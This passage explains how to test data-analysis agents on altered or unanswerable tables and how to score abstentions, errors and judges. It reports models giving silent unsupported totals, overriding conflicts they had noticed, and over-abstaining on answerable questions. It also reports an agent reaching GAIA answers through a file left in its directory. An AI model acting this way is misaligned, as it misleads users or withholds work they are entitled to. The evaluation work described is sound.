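Changing names and ids can easily change the correct answer by accident. Before giving Northgate Supplies the id 141, the tester has to search every file for that id, including forms such as "0141". If another customer already has it, the edit would merge two customers. The new id must also replace 205 wherever Harrow Tools appeared, or a join between the customer and sales files will lose the 30,000.

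Reformatting ids carries a similar risk. If two branches number their customers separately, A-114 and B-114 can be different customers, and an operator that removes the prefixes would merge them. Swapping look-alike characters can also merge the ids S05 and 505. A program can check for this by replacing every O with 0, every I with 1 and every S with 5 in the original ids. Any ids that become identical are unsafe for the swapping operator.

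The names also need checking, because a notes column might record that customer 114 used to trade as Northgate Supplies. The supposedly different company would then look like a variant.

Ma and colleagues take their reference answers from the unaltered data, so a corrupted id can't affect them. The alterations could still make a question unanswerable, so two of the researchers independently solved every question.

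As with reworded questions, the tester should run the two Northgate edits separately before combining them. An agent that handles each edit alone but fails on the combination may be switching between strict and loose matching depending on which problem it notices first. A total of 95,000 would be a strong sign that it has done both kinds of matching badly.

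## Scoring correct answers, abstentions and errors

A total of 95,000 for Northgate Supply is wrong whatever caused it. But when one of the amounts is blank, every total is wrong, and the agent succeeds only by abstaining. The tester therefore has to record whether the data support an answer as well as what the agent did:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable item | Success | Error | Over-abstention |
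| Unanswerable item | Not possible | Error | Success, if the reason is right |

A concrete answer to an unanswerable item is an error even if it matches the answer to the clean version. If the 25,000 has been blanked out and nothing else in the files reveals it, an agent that reports 80,000 has either guessed or seen the clean version.

Coverage is the share of all questions to which the agent gives an answer, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which the agent abstains. Suppose two agents take a test with 120 answerable and 80 unanswerable items:

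| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 90 | 70 |
| Answerable, wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Answerable, abstained | 10 | 45 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 50 | 60 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 30 | 20 |
| Coverage | 70.0% | 47.5% |
| Selective error | 35.7% | 26.3% |
| Over-abstention | 8.3% | 37.5% |

B makes half as many errors as A, but it declines to answer more than a third of the questions that can be answered from the data. An analyst who checks every figure against the invoices would probably prefer A, while someone who sends the figures straight to investors would want B.

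Selective error depends heavily on how many unanswerable items the tester included. On the answerable items alone, it is 18.2 percent for A and 6.7 percent for B. The counts are therefore worth publishing along with the rates, so that readers can recalculate the rates for a different mix of items.

### Putting a price on errors

To rank the agents with a single number, the tester has to decide how much an error costs. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, proposed a score for text-to-SQL systems that makes this cost explicit. Each item earns:

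- 1 for a right answer to an answerable question, or an abstention on an unanswerable one
- 0 for abstaining on an answerable question
- −c for any error

The final score is the average over all items. The penalty c is the number of successes that one error cancels out. In the example, A scores (140 − 50c)/200 and B scores (130 − 25c)/200:

| Penalty c | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 65% |
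| 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 45% | 52.5% |

Anyone who thinks that a wrong total does even half as much harm as a right one does good should choose B.

An agent that abstains on everything scores 40 percent here, whatever the penalty c. A falls below this once c exceeds 1.2, and B once c exceeds 2. Lee and colleagues call a system deployable if it scores above zero, and they accept that an agent that never answers meets this condition. That agent's score seems a better minimum, since a system that can't beat it adds nothing.

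The ranking also depends on the share of unanswerable questions. If only 5 percent of the questions were unanswerable and both agents kept the same success rates on each type, A would lead at c = 1, by 56.7 to 54.0 percent. A tester who can estimate how often users ask unanswerable questions can weight the two groups to match.

In TrustSQL, half of the test questions are unanswerable. Many refer to a column that would fit the database but doesn't exist. For example, one question is about the average attendance capacity of an orchestra's shows, but the database records only attendance. The system averaged the attendance column and returned 1326.4.

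Lee and colleagues set the error penalty c to 0, to 10 and to the number of test items. At the last setting, a single error makes the whole score negative. One of their systems used GPT-4o to filter out unanswerable questions and GPT-3.5 to write the SQL. On questions about flights, it scored 88.9 percent with no penalty and −2.5 percent at c = 10. When GPT-4o also checked the finished queries, it scored 54.5 percent with no penalty and 51.4 percent at c = 10. Across 14 methods and four datasets, only two of the 56 scores at c = 10 beat the 50 percent that a system would get by always abstaining. One of those two came from a method that wrote a single correct query and abstained on everything else. Current models would score higher than these older ones, but a large penalty will still favor very cautious systems.

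TrustSQL's method needs two changes for a data-analysis agent. It treats a request for the three features that most influence attendance as unanswerable, because SQL can't do the analysis. An agent with Python might be able to, so the tester has to judge answerability by the agent's tools as well as its data. TrustSQL also gives full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question even when the agent's reason is wrong. This needs changing because an agent that says a customer is missing, when the problem is a blank amount, sends the user looking in the wrong place.

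### Refusals in TrustDABench

Shi and colleagues require a model to refuse for the right reason. On the evidence-breaking items in TrustDABench, a full refusal earns 1. A partial refusal, which recognises the problem but still offers a speculative or substitute result, earns 0.5, and any other response earns 0. GPT-5.5 had the best average, 24.21 percent, followed by Qwen3.7-Max with 14.92 percent.

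The pooled score for all eight models was 16.49 percent when evidence was missing and 0.46 percent when it conflicted. No model exceeded 1.54 percent on the conflicts. Code often stops with an error when a column or file is missing, which can prompt the model to check the data again, but conflicting values don't interrupt it. In one item, the constructor added a second row for the same range hoods, with the same barcode range, that gave the number launched as 25 instead of 43. The correct total was either 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which row was right, but Claude Sonnet 5 added both rows and reported 1,176.

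Models sometimes found the problem and continued anyway. GPT-5.5 compared two columns that were both headed "Total Score" and found differences in 399 rows. It then used the column that pandas had left without a suffix, as if the missing suffix marked it as the official score. Qwen3.6 27B noticed that one of two lists of people was missing but still reported that the lists had 0 people in common.

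Shi and colleagues attribute the failures on AIDABench-QA, one of their two source collections, to stages of the analysis. But they assign each stage according to the operator that altered the item, so the shares largely reflect how many items of each type there were:

| Stage at which the model should have stopped | Share of failures | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the question to a column that is gone | 27.1% | 31.1% |
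| Noticing that two columns share a header | 19.6% | 16.4% |
| Checking for blank values | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| Checking for conflicting values | 16.7% | 13.9% |
| Noticing a gap that affects a later step | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| Checking that every file is there | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Recovering lost structure, such as sheet names | 3.3% | 2.8% |

Models did somewhat worse on conflicts than on missing columns. Finding where in its work a model went wrong would require reading the logs.

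The count of silent errors, where the model gives an unsupported answer without warning, is more informative. These made up 74.8 percent of the AIDABench-QA cases without a valid refusal, or about 61 percent of all responses to its unanswerable items. In the remaining failures, the model overrode a problem it had recognised, ran out of steps or returned nothing usable.

### Were the models allowed to refuse?

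A model can get a low refusal score because it followed its instructions. If it is told to "return only the number", it has no way to abstain. Shi and colleagues publish the prompts they used to build and validate the items, but not the instructions that the eight models received with each question. They report that a prompt alerting models to such damage raises the scores significantly, though the scores remain low. The published results therefore don't show how much of the failure comes from missing the problem and how much from treating a number as compulsory.

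A tester can settle this by telling the agent that it may decline if the data don't support an answer, and by publishing the exact wording. The tester has to give the same permission on answerable items, because it may also cause over-abstention. Shi and colleagues report no over-abstention rate. One could be calculated from their answer-preserving items, but their attack success rate combines refusals and wrong numbers into a single count of failures.

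### Half credit for an answer with a warning

Partial refusals vary widely in usefulness. Suppose the 25,000 sale amount is blank and the agent replies, "At least 55,000, but one amount is missing." If there are no refunds, this is true and more useful than a bare refusal. Another agent might say it assumed the missing sale was the average of the other two, and report a total of 82,500. Both replies mention the gap and give a figure, so both would earn half credit at most.

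An agent can also state its assumption and still answer a different question from the one the user asked. One TrustDABench item asks which store had the oldest staff in each month. The benchmark's constructor had merged ten monthly sheets without keeping the months. GPT-5.5 grouped the staff by the month in which they were hired and said so. A careful reader might spot the mistake from that disclosure, but the table GPT-5.5 produced is of no use.

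Scoring would be fairer if it recorded separately whether the agent discloses the gap and whether its figure is correct as described. "At least 55,000" and "1,151 or 1,133, depending on which row is right" would then both get full credit. This matches the rule for ambiguous questions, which lets an agent give each possible figure with its assumption. The 82,500 might still get half credit, and the table of hiring months might get none.

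These are the average scores in TrustDABench if a partial refusal earns nothing, half a point or a full point. The outer columns are recalculations from the published refusal rates:

| Model | No credit | Half credit (published) | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.5% | 24.2% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.5% | 14.9% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.9% | 13.6% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 16.1% |
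| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 9.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.2% | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.7% | 6.0% | 8.4% |

The top four models keep the same order under all three rules, so the choice of half credit doesn't affect which model ranks first. GPT-5.5, the top model, scores nearly twice as high under the most generous rule as under the strictest. Even with full credit, it fails about two-thirds of the items.

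### Matched pairs of tasks

A test can catch both an agent that answers when it should abstain and one that abstains when it could answer by pairing each unanswerable item with an answerable one. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 such pairs for agents that use tools. The tasks in a pair differ by one change to the request, the tools or the stored data. The agent should complete one task and either decline the other or ask for clarification. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document, but in the altered task a registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one.

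The main measure is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always declines scores 0. An agent that acts at random with probability p has a p(1 − p) chance of getting both right, which is at most 25 percent.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent. On average, the models handled 80.6 percent of the tasks they should complete and 59.1 percent of those they should decline. Claude Opus 4.7 came within 0.1 points of Gemini, but it handled fewer of the tasks it should complete (76.5 percent, against Gemini's 90.5) and more of those it should decline (79.0 percent, against 65.4). As with agents A and B, the choice between them depends on how much harm an error does.

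Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories, with an average paired accuracy of 28 percent. It is one of three categories where the problem shows up only once the agent uses its tools. Across those three, the problem had already appeared in a tool's output in 74 percent of the failures to abstain. Together with the cases in TrustDABench, this suggests that making agents look at more of the data would prevent only some of these failures.

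Half of the pairs involve changing something, such as sending an email or moving money. The other 132 ask only for a report or an analysis, which is closer to the work of a data-analysis agent. Models declined 61.8 percent of the reporting tasks that they should have declined, a much larger share than they refused in TrustDABench. The two tests use different tasks and scoring rules, so the gap could have many causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first in Liu and colleagues' test but seventh of eight at refusing in TrustDABench, so a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

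Liu and colleagues also found that in 17.8 percent of the runs in which the agent should have declined, it stopped without taking a forbidden action, refusing or asking for clarification. For a data-analysis agent, such an empty reply is safer than a wrong total but doesn't tell the user what to fix. It should be counted separately from proper abstentions and from errors.

AbstentionBench, an earlier test released by Kirichenko and colleagues in 2025, measures abstention in ordinary question answering. According to Liu and colleagues, it has 35,000 unanswerable questions in six scenarios, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem of abstention. The model responds only once, so the test can't show whether the model would detect a problem that appears only after it opens a file.

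### Confidence thresholds and risk-coverage curves

Some systems calculate a confidence score for each answer and abstain if the score is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective error. A risk-coverage curve plots selective error at each level of coverage. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be roughly flat, because abstaining would remove right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

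In October 2026, Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested the confidence score of a commercial system made by the company they founded. The system had GPT-5.1 answer each question five times and showed the first answer. One simple measure of confidence is how many of the five queries, including the first, return the same result as the answer shown. These points on the risk-coverage curve come from their counts of right and wrong answers:

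| When the system shows the answer | Spider: coverage | Spider: selective error | BIRD: coverage | BIRD: selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 5 agree | 90.4% | 4.5% | 75.6% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 agree | 93.9% | 5.1% | 84.8% | 11.8% |
| Always | 100% | 7.4% | 100% | 17.5% |

Agreement helps on both test sets, but the same threshold gives more than twice the selective error on BIRD. A developer who saw only the Spider results might promise users that fewer than 5 percent of the answers shown would be wrong, which would be false on BIRD. Coverage also fell because the threshold rejected more answers to BIRD's harder questions, but it did not reject enough wrong ones to keep the error rate down.

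This comparison is only indirect evidence about altered data. BIRD and Spider are different collections, and Venkat and Anjali chose the thresholds by design instead of fitting them to either one. They didn't test a threshold tuned on clean tables against altered versions of the same tables. In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang studied answering and abstaining in question-answering systems under a change of domain.

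A threshold set on clean data fails when the same score no longer corresponds to the same error rate. Suppose all five queries agree on 80 of 100 clean items and 4 of those answers are wrong, a selective error of 5 percent. The tester then adds subtotal rows to the tables. If the model overlooks them in the same way every time, all five queries may agree on the wrong total of 160,000. They could still agree on 80 items, but with 20 wrong answers. Selective error would then be 25 percent, which a dashboard tracking coverage wouldn't show because coverage is unchanged.

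Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative example of such a consistent misreading. A query counts the sites in one state that hold a certain chemical and returns 2, when the true number is 213. The organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago and now records the state in each site's identifier. Repeating the question won't help if the model relies on the location column every time.

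Other warning signs can also become unreliable on new data. In two runs on BIRD, answers based on an empty final result were right only 6.5 and 3.2 percent of the time, so an empty result seemed a strong reason to abstain. On Spider, 73.0 percent of such answers were right. Venkat and Anjali had recorded their prediction for Spider in advance and reported that it failed.

The system's original confidence score was based on both agreement among its five queries and a checklist of possible faults. Using this score on Spider, the system withheld 49.0 percent of correct answers and 54.8 percent of wrong ones, which was barely better than withholding answers at random. Much of the problem came from unsupported remarks in the commentary around an answer, which lowered the score even when the figure was right. When the system instead required at least three of the five queries to agree, it withheld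 3.7 percent of correct answers and 35.6 percent of wrong ones.

Comparing the results of two models may catch some errors that one model makes repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a different result from GPT-5.1 on 28.0 percent of the Spider questions. GPT-5.1 was right on 81.0 percent of those questions, compared with 92.6 percent overall. Disagreement is therefore a reason to be cautious, but a system that withheld every disputed answer would also withhold many correct ones.

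A tester can check a threshold by drawing separate curves for the clean and altered items and marking the threshold on both. The threshold should be the same on both curves. If the tester adjusts it after seeing the altered items, the result shows what a better-tuned system could do but gives little information about the system that users have.

### When a model does the marking

A program can easily compare a reported total with 80,000, but recognising every valid way of saying that an amount is missing is much harder to program, so researchers often leave this to another language model. In Liu and colleagues' test, a program checks the log for forbidden actions while GPT-5.4 judges the agent's reply. In 98 cases, the log showed that the agent had taken a forbidden action, but the judge accepted its reply as an abstention. Most work by data-analysis agents, including any task that only asks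 for a report, has no such action to check for, so the result depends on the judge alone.

In TrustDABench, the judge receives the question, the expected reason for refusing and the model's final answer. It gives no credit for a refusal with a different reason. This prevents vague refusals from scoring well, but it can also penalise a valid objection other than the expected one. Shi and colleagues report no check of the judge's accuracy.

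In Venkat and Anjali's tests, the share of GPT-5.1's answers marked correct varied with the marking method. BIRD's own rule, which requires identical results, accepted 54.2 percent. A model that compared the answers with the references and allowed for differences of form accepted 72.9 percent. Venkat and Anjali then lost their test software and rebuilt it, and the new version of the model marker accepted 82.6 percent of essentially the same answers. Of the 1,430 answers that both versions marked, 114 were marked wrong by the first version and right by the second, and 18 the reverse. Some of the remaining difference arose because the two versions excluded different answers as unclear.

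None of the three figures is clearly correct. The strict rule rejects correct answers that give a name instead of an id, and it treats faulty reference queries as correct. The second model marker may be too lenient. Two people marked ten answers to Spider questions without seeing its decisions and agreed with it on all ten, but ten answers are far too few to rule out leniency.

Changing the marking method can affect scores more than it affects comparisons between systems. Agreement among the five queries beat the original confidence score under every marking method. However, adding fault checks to agreement made the ranking of answers slightly worse under the model's marks on Spider and slightly better under the strict rule. Differences that small are not reliable enough to report from a single set of marks.

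Judging an answer is harder without a reference answer. Venkat and Anjali planted errors in correct answers, 60 of each kind, and had GPT-5 mini look for several of these kinds. It flagged 96.7 percent of the wrong aggregates and 83.3 percent of the wrong time windows, but only 63.3 percent of the answers that flipped the question's intent and 55.0 percent of those that left part of the question unanswered. Ordinary programs caught every invented table, bad join and misquoted number.

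The judge's mistakes change the score more when the penalty is large. If the judge accepts a wrong answer to an unanswerable item as an abstention, that item's score rises from −c to 1. With 200 items, one such mistake adds 1 percentage point to the overall score at c = 1 and 5.5 points at c = 10. At c = 1, eight mistakes in A's favor would put it ahead of B.

The tester can have the agent fill in separate fields for its answer, any assumptions and what is missing. A program can then count abstentions and compare figures, so the judge only has to assess the reasons. In the example, A and B together gave only 160 replies to unanswerable items, so a person could mark them all without knowing which agent wrote each one. For a larger test, the person can mark a random sample of the replies that the judge accepted and another of those it rejected. Checking only the rejections would find refusals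 that the judge missed, but none of the wrong answers that it accepted.

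## Measuring how far performance falls and why

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions about ordinary tables, then the same 100 questions after a tester has made answer-preserving changes to the tables. It gets 80 right before the changes and 70 afterwards. These totals don't show how many answers changed, so the tester compares each altered item with its own clean version:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
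|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 64 | 16 |
| Clean version wrong | 6 | 14 |

After the changes, the agent got 16 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 6 right that it had previously missed. Using the same questions in the clean and altered tests keeps differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison. If the altered test used different, harder questions, scores could fall by the same amount even if the alterations had no effect.

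Evidence-breaking items need a separate table, because the right response changes from a number to an abstention.

### Three ways to state the loss

The agent's score falls from 80 to 70 out of 100, a net drop of 10 points. The attack made 16 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right, so the loss is 16 points if the tester counts only the answers that became wrong. The attack success rate is 20 percent, which is those 16 answers divided by the 80 that were right before the attack.

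Shi and colleagues report the attack success rate (ASR) and the loss without repairs, which they call the robustness accuracy drop (RAD). Their formulas allow for several altered versions of each question:

ASR = Σ_i Σ_j c_i(1 − a_ij) / Σ_i Σ_j c_i

RAD = (1/N) Σ_{i∈S} c_i(1 − ā_i)

Here c_i is 1 if the model gets clean question i right and 0 if it doesn't, and a_ij is the same score for altered version j of that question. ā_i is the average of a_ij over the altered versions of question i. S is the set of questions with at least one altered version, and N is the total number of original questions. With one altered version of each of the 100 questions, ASR is 16/80 and RAD is 16/100.

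The two formulas weight questions differently. If an agent solves two clean questions, then fails six of the eight altered versions of the first and passes the only altered version of the second, ASR is six failures in nine attempts, or 67 percent. RAD averages the results within each question and then across questions, so it is the mean of 75 percent and 0, or 37.5 percent.

RAD also depends on how many questions the tester managed to alter. In TrustDABench, 152 of the 226 AIDABench-QA questions have an answer-preserving version, as do 221 of the 257 DABench questions. The remaining questions count toward N but can't add a failure, so RAD isn't comparable between the two collections.

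The measures can rank models differently even within one collection. On AIDABench-QA, Qwen3-30B-A3B has an ASR of 34.93 percent, about twice GPT-5.5's 17.01 percent. Yet its RAD is lower, at 8.05 percent against 9.23 percent, presumably because it solved far fewer clean questions and so had fewer correct answers that could turn wrong. A low RAD is therefore not a reason to choose one model over the other unless clean accuracy is reported with it.

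### Could the drop be chance?

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the pairs in which the outcome changed. If the alterations had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and 22 changes would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 6 about 5 percent of the time (exact p = 0.052). This is borderline evidence of a drop. The true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 20 points. Ignoring the pairing and treating the 80 and the 70 as results from unrelated groups of questions would raise p to 0.10.

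The same net difference between two systems can be strong or weak evidence. Ye (2026), in *AI Data Analysis*, compared an agent that could revise its queries with a model that had one attempt per question in each run. Both went through 126 database questions three times. The agent was ahead by 7 questions both when Ye counted questions answered correctly at least once (p = 0.016) and when Ye counted those answered correctly all three times (p = 0.19). These p-values imply that, on the first count, the agent succeeded on 7 questions where the model failed, and the model succeeded on none where the agent failed. On the second count, the corresponding numbers were 14 and 7.

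McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but versions of the same question are not. For example, the 100 altered items might come from only 25 questions, with four versions each. The agent gets 20 of the clean questions right, but then fails every version of four of them. It also gets three versions right for each of two questions it had failed. There are still 16 losses and 6 gains, but they come from only six questions.

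The tester can deal with this by averaging the versions, so that each question contributes one difference between its clean and altered scores. The differences are 1 for each of the four lost questions, −0.75 for each of the two that improved, and 0 for the rest. A sign-flip permutation test then tries every combination of signs for the nonzero differences and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. This happens in 16 of the 64 combinations, so p is 0.25, which makes the result weak rather than borderline.

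TrustDABench has an average of 4.4 answer-preserving versions per altered question in AIDABench-QA and 2.1 in DABench. Versions of the same question are related, so the benchmark's 1,135 items give less evidence than 1,135 independent items would. Questions that share an altered table are also related, and when one bad edit could affect all of them, the tester should average by table rather than by question.

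### Lucky successes

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. The attack success rate is calculated from questions that the agent solved once, and it solved some of those by luck.

Suppose an agent always solves 64 of 100 clean items, solves another 32 half the time, and never solves the last 4. Its first run gives about 80 right answers, 16 of them by luck. If the tester reruns the same clean items, about 8 of those 16 will fail, which gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 10 percent (8 of 80) even though nobody changed anything. About 8 of the 16 items that failed by bad luck will now be solved, so the total stays near 80. Luck therefore inflates ASR and RAD but, on average, not the net drop.

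Suppose an agent answers 80 items correctly, then fails 16 of them when they are altered and 8 when they are rerun unchanged. Half of the apparent drop is then ordinary variation between runs. A fair comparison is 72 correct on the clean rerun against 64 on the altered version. One rerun gives only a rough estimate, so it is better to run both versions of every item several times and compare their average success rates.

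Shi and colleagues use one clean result per question and report no clean rerun. The lowest average ASR in their test, Claude Sonnet 5's 9.10 percent, is below the 10 percent that the imaginary agent gets from luck alone. Some alterations clearly did more harm than others, so luck can't explain all the failures, but the published figures don't show how much of each model's ASR is due to luck.

An agent's total score can stay nearly the same across runs while its answers to individual questions change. One version of Ye's agent scored 91.3, 91.3 and 90.5 percent in three runs, but it got 18 of the 126 questions right in some runs and wrong in others. On another database, seven questions that had passed in a single run failed in all three later runs.

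### How much agents vary

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The most useful one here is outcome consistency. The tester runs each of T tasks several times and records p̂_t, the share of successful runs on task t:

C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds in exactly half. An early version of the formula, corrected in the final paper, used the wrong estimate of variance and gave 0 to every task with mixed results.

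Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives corrected scores for 15 agents on two benchmarks, GAIA (multi-step questions that often require web browsing or attached files) and τ-bench (customer service). Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, but a high score can reflect consistent failure. The least accurate agent succeeds only 16.7 percent of the time yet scores 0.80, largely because it fails so many tasks on every attempt.

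These figures can also be used to estimate the share of successes that would become failures on a rerun. Because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), that share is roughly (1 − C_out) / (4 × accuracy). It is about 5 percent for an agent with 80.0 percent accuracy and a consistency of 0.85, and about 22 percent for one with 50.3 percent accuracy and a consistency of 0.55. An attack success rate of 20 percent would therefore be worrying for the first agent but unremarkable for the second. Neither benchmark tests data analysis, so testers still have to measure how much their own agents' results vary between runs.

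Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as altered accuracy divided by clean accuracy, capped at 1. In the 100-item example, it is 70/80, or 0.875. Because the cap removes chance gains but not chance losses, an agent unaffected by the alterations would average slightly below 1.

Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* reports that twelve agents scored between 0.60 and 0.94 on GAIA when instructions were reworded. When the environment changed, such as through reordered fields or different date formats, they scored between 0.67 and 1.00, with four agents at 1.00.

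### Variation in the marking

The method of marking can add variation of its own. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, measured this for two supply-chain analytics agents at Amazon. They saved the agents' logs and marked the same logs five times, so any change of verdict had to come from the marking. They then tested how well each method found faults in 72 labelled cases, of which 33 had at least one:

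| Marking method | Same verdict all five times | Faulty cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Evals: a model reads the full log | 82% | 30 of 33 | 4 of 39 |
| PromptFoo: a model reads the answer and some context | 92% | 29 of 33 | 19 of 39 |
| Agenta: a program compares text | 100% | 33 of 33 | 39 of 39 |

Agenta never changed its verdicts, but it flagged every case, so its consistency doesn't show that it was reliable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra variation in Strands Evals to its deeper assessments. That may be part of the reason, but the PromptFoo judges also ran at temperature 0, which keeps randomness low, while the Strands judges used the default.

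Consistency varies widely between judges, which the averages don't show. In Strands Evals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its verdict on whether an answer was faithful to the data, while Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict on style all five times in only 20 percent of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that model judges aren't consistent enough to approve or block a software release automatically, though they are useful for spotting patterns over many cases.

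The human labels also contained errors. The frameworks flagged nine cases that the human reviewer had passed, and the reviewer agreed on a second look that they were faulty. In four of them, the agent had called a forecast well calibrated when the data showed a systematic bias. Changing labels after seeing a framework's output could favor that framework, but excluding the nine cases hardly changed the results.

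A tester who uses a model judge can have it grade the same replies to the clean and altered inputs twice. Any change in the verdict on a reply comes from the judge rather than the agent.

### Changing one thing at a time

Once the drop is larger than reruns and marking can explain, the tester can look for its cause. As with the two Northgate edits, it helps to try each change alone before combining them. Here are invented scores for 100 sales items with an unfamiliar word in the question, a subtotal row in the table, or both:

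| | Original table | Subtotal row added |
|---|---|---|
| Question says "sales" | 80 right | 74 right |
| Question says "turnover" | 76 right | 60 right |

The new word lowers the score by 4 points and the subtotal by 6. If the effects added up, the agent would get 70 right with both changes. It gets 60, so the combination lowers the score by another 10 points. The estimate of this extra loss uses all four scores, so it varies more by chance than the estimate of a single drop and needs more items or runs.

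The number of failures can also exaggerate the number of causes and the work needed to fix them. Zhang and colleagues traced six failed cases to one mistake. The agent tried to read the last character of a product id with a command that its database didn't support. The database returned empty text instead of an error, so the query matched no rows and the agent reported that there was no data. Earlier tests had missed the fault because their questions either covered whole categories or used product ids written directly into the query.

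### Noticing a problem and handling it

An agent that includes a subtotal row when it adds up a total may not have noticed that the row was a subtotal, or it may have noticed and not known how to handle it. To find out which, the tester can ask the question again with the sentence "Some rows are subtotals." If the agent then answers correctly, it can handle subtotals but didn't notice this one.

Chen and Arifuzzaman build DiscRun-Bench around this method in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*. The benchmark has ten groups of data-preparation tasks with 33 variants. Within a group, the data and their hazards stay the same, but one version of the prompt mentions no hazard and others name one. A program scores whether the data are correct separately from whether the agent pointed out the hazard.

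Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 57 percent of the hazards that the prompt didn't mention and 76 percent of those that it named. Some, but not all, of its failures were therefore failures to notice the hazard. The type of hazard made a much bigger difference. Haiku missed 1 of 19 cases in which units needed converting, but all 18 in which the documentation described the wrong file format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed none of the 19 unit cases and 18 of the 19 file-format cases.

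Those last figures may reflect the marking as much as the models. The marking program looks for set keywords in the written answer, so an agent that describes the problem in other words can be counted as having missed it. When two capable models are scored as missing nearly every instance of one hazard, it is worth reading some of their answers before concluding that they can't detect it.

A hint can also help by narrowing the range of things to try. On a task about a loan registry, Sonnet took 19 steps without a hint and only partly succeeded, but it passed in 11 steps with one hint and 16 with another. An agent with a limited number of steps benefits from having fewer things to try, even if it had already noticed the problem.

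DiscRun-Bench also varies the instructions and documentation one at a time. Extra documentation helped on some tasks, but it caused Sonnet to run out of steps on one that required merging several sources. The paper classifies this failure as missing or malformed output, a category that covers quite different problems. Most failures by two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fell into this category. GPT-4o-mini averaged 19.1 steps and often came close to its limit of 30, while Flash-Lite stopped after an average of 2.7. A higher limit might therefore help GPT-4o-mini but would not help Flash-Lite.

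### Faults in the test

Some failures come from the software around the agent. In 22 of 147 runs, the marking program rejected an otherwise acceptable answer because Haiku had submitted it inside one extra layer of formatting. Chen and Arifuzzaman later tried to mark these answers again but had kept only about 30 percent of them, so they could only give a range for Haiku's corrected average score, 0.74 to 0.84, compared with the original 0.71.

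Ye describes a larger fault in an early experiment with 40 questions about Sakila, a well-known sample database. The agent often found the right answer and then ran another query to check it, but the marking program treated the last query as the answer. The agent's score rose from 32 to 84 percent after Ye corrected the program and told the agent not to finish with a check.

Ye attributes the whole 52-point gain to correcting answers wrongly marked as failures, but the evidence doesn't quite support this because Ye also changed the agent's instructions before rerunning the questions. The counts are also inconsistent, since the 31 reported failures among 40 questions would leave a score of 22.5 percent. Still, the marking fault was real, and Ye says that 27 of the failures had a right answer earlier in the log. Having the agent label its final answer is a better fix than forbidding a last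 check, which may discourage useful checking.

A marking fault is especially misleading when it affects altered items more often than clean ones. If a strange table makes an agent check its work more, the "last query" rule will fail more of its answers on altered tables, and the agent's extra care will be mistaken for fragility. A missing software component can also distort the comparison. Princeton's researchers found that their agent had failed every task with an Excel file because of one missing import. If the clean item were a CSV file and the altered one a workbook, the agent would seem unable to read several sheets.

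Faults can also raise scores. The same researchers found that their agent could find the answers to GAIA questions in a file in its working directory and in copies online, so they removed the answers from the file and blocked the common copies. Wrong reference answers can make scores too high or too low.

A practical check is to read the logs of all the broken pairs and a sample of the unchanged ones. In the 100-item example, that means the 16 broken pairs and perhaps 16 of the other 84.

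### When the model already knows the clean data

An agent can seem more fragile than it is if its model has memorised the clean test items. If the model has seen a public database and its questions, its clean score will be too high. An alteration that removes this advantage lowers the score, even if the altered table is no harder to understand.

Ye tested for this by asking a model to list Sakila's table and column names from memory. It listed them all, along with the default rental rate of 4.99. This shows that the model had memorised details of the database, but it does not show that the model had memorised answers to questions about it. Ye used Sakila only to develop the method, and none of the paper's main accuracy figures depends on it.

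To reduce the effect of memory, Ye renames tables and columns, so that `rental.rental_date` becomes `rntl.rnt_dt`, and adds new tables that the model can't have seen. The ids in the new tables start at 1001, while the old customer ids run from 1 to 599. If the agent joins the wrong tables, no ids match, so the mistake is easy to spot.

Abbreviated names are an imperfect test of memory because `rnt_dt` is also harder to understand than `rental_date`. Performance could drop because the model had memorized the original names or because the new ones are less clear. Equally clear names, such as `hire.hire_date`, would make a better control.

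The tester can then run three versions of each item: the original, a renamed version, and a renamed version with the alteration. If the scores are 90, 80 and 76, the alteration accounts for 4 of the 14 points lost and the new names account for the other 10. If the new names are as clear as the old ones, the most likely explanation for those 10 points is that the agent remembered the original items.

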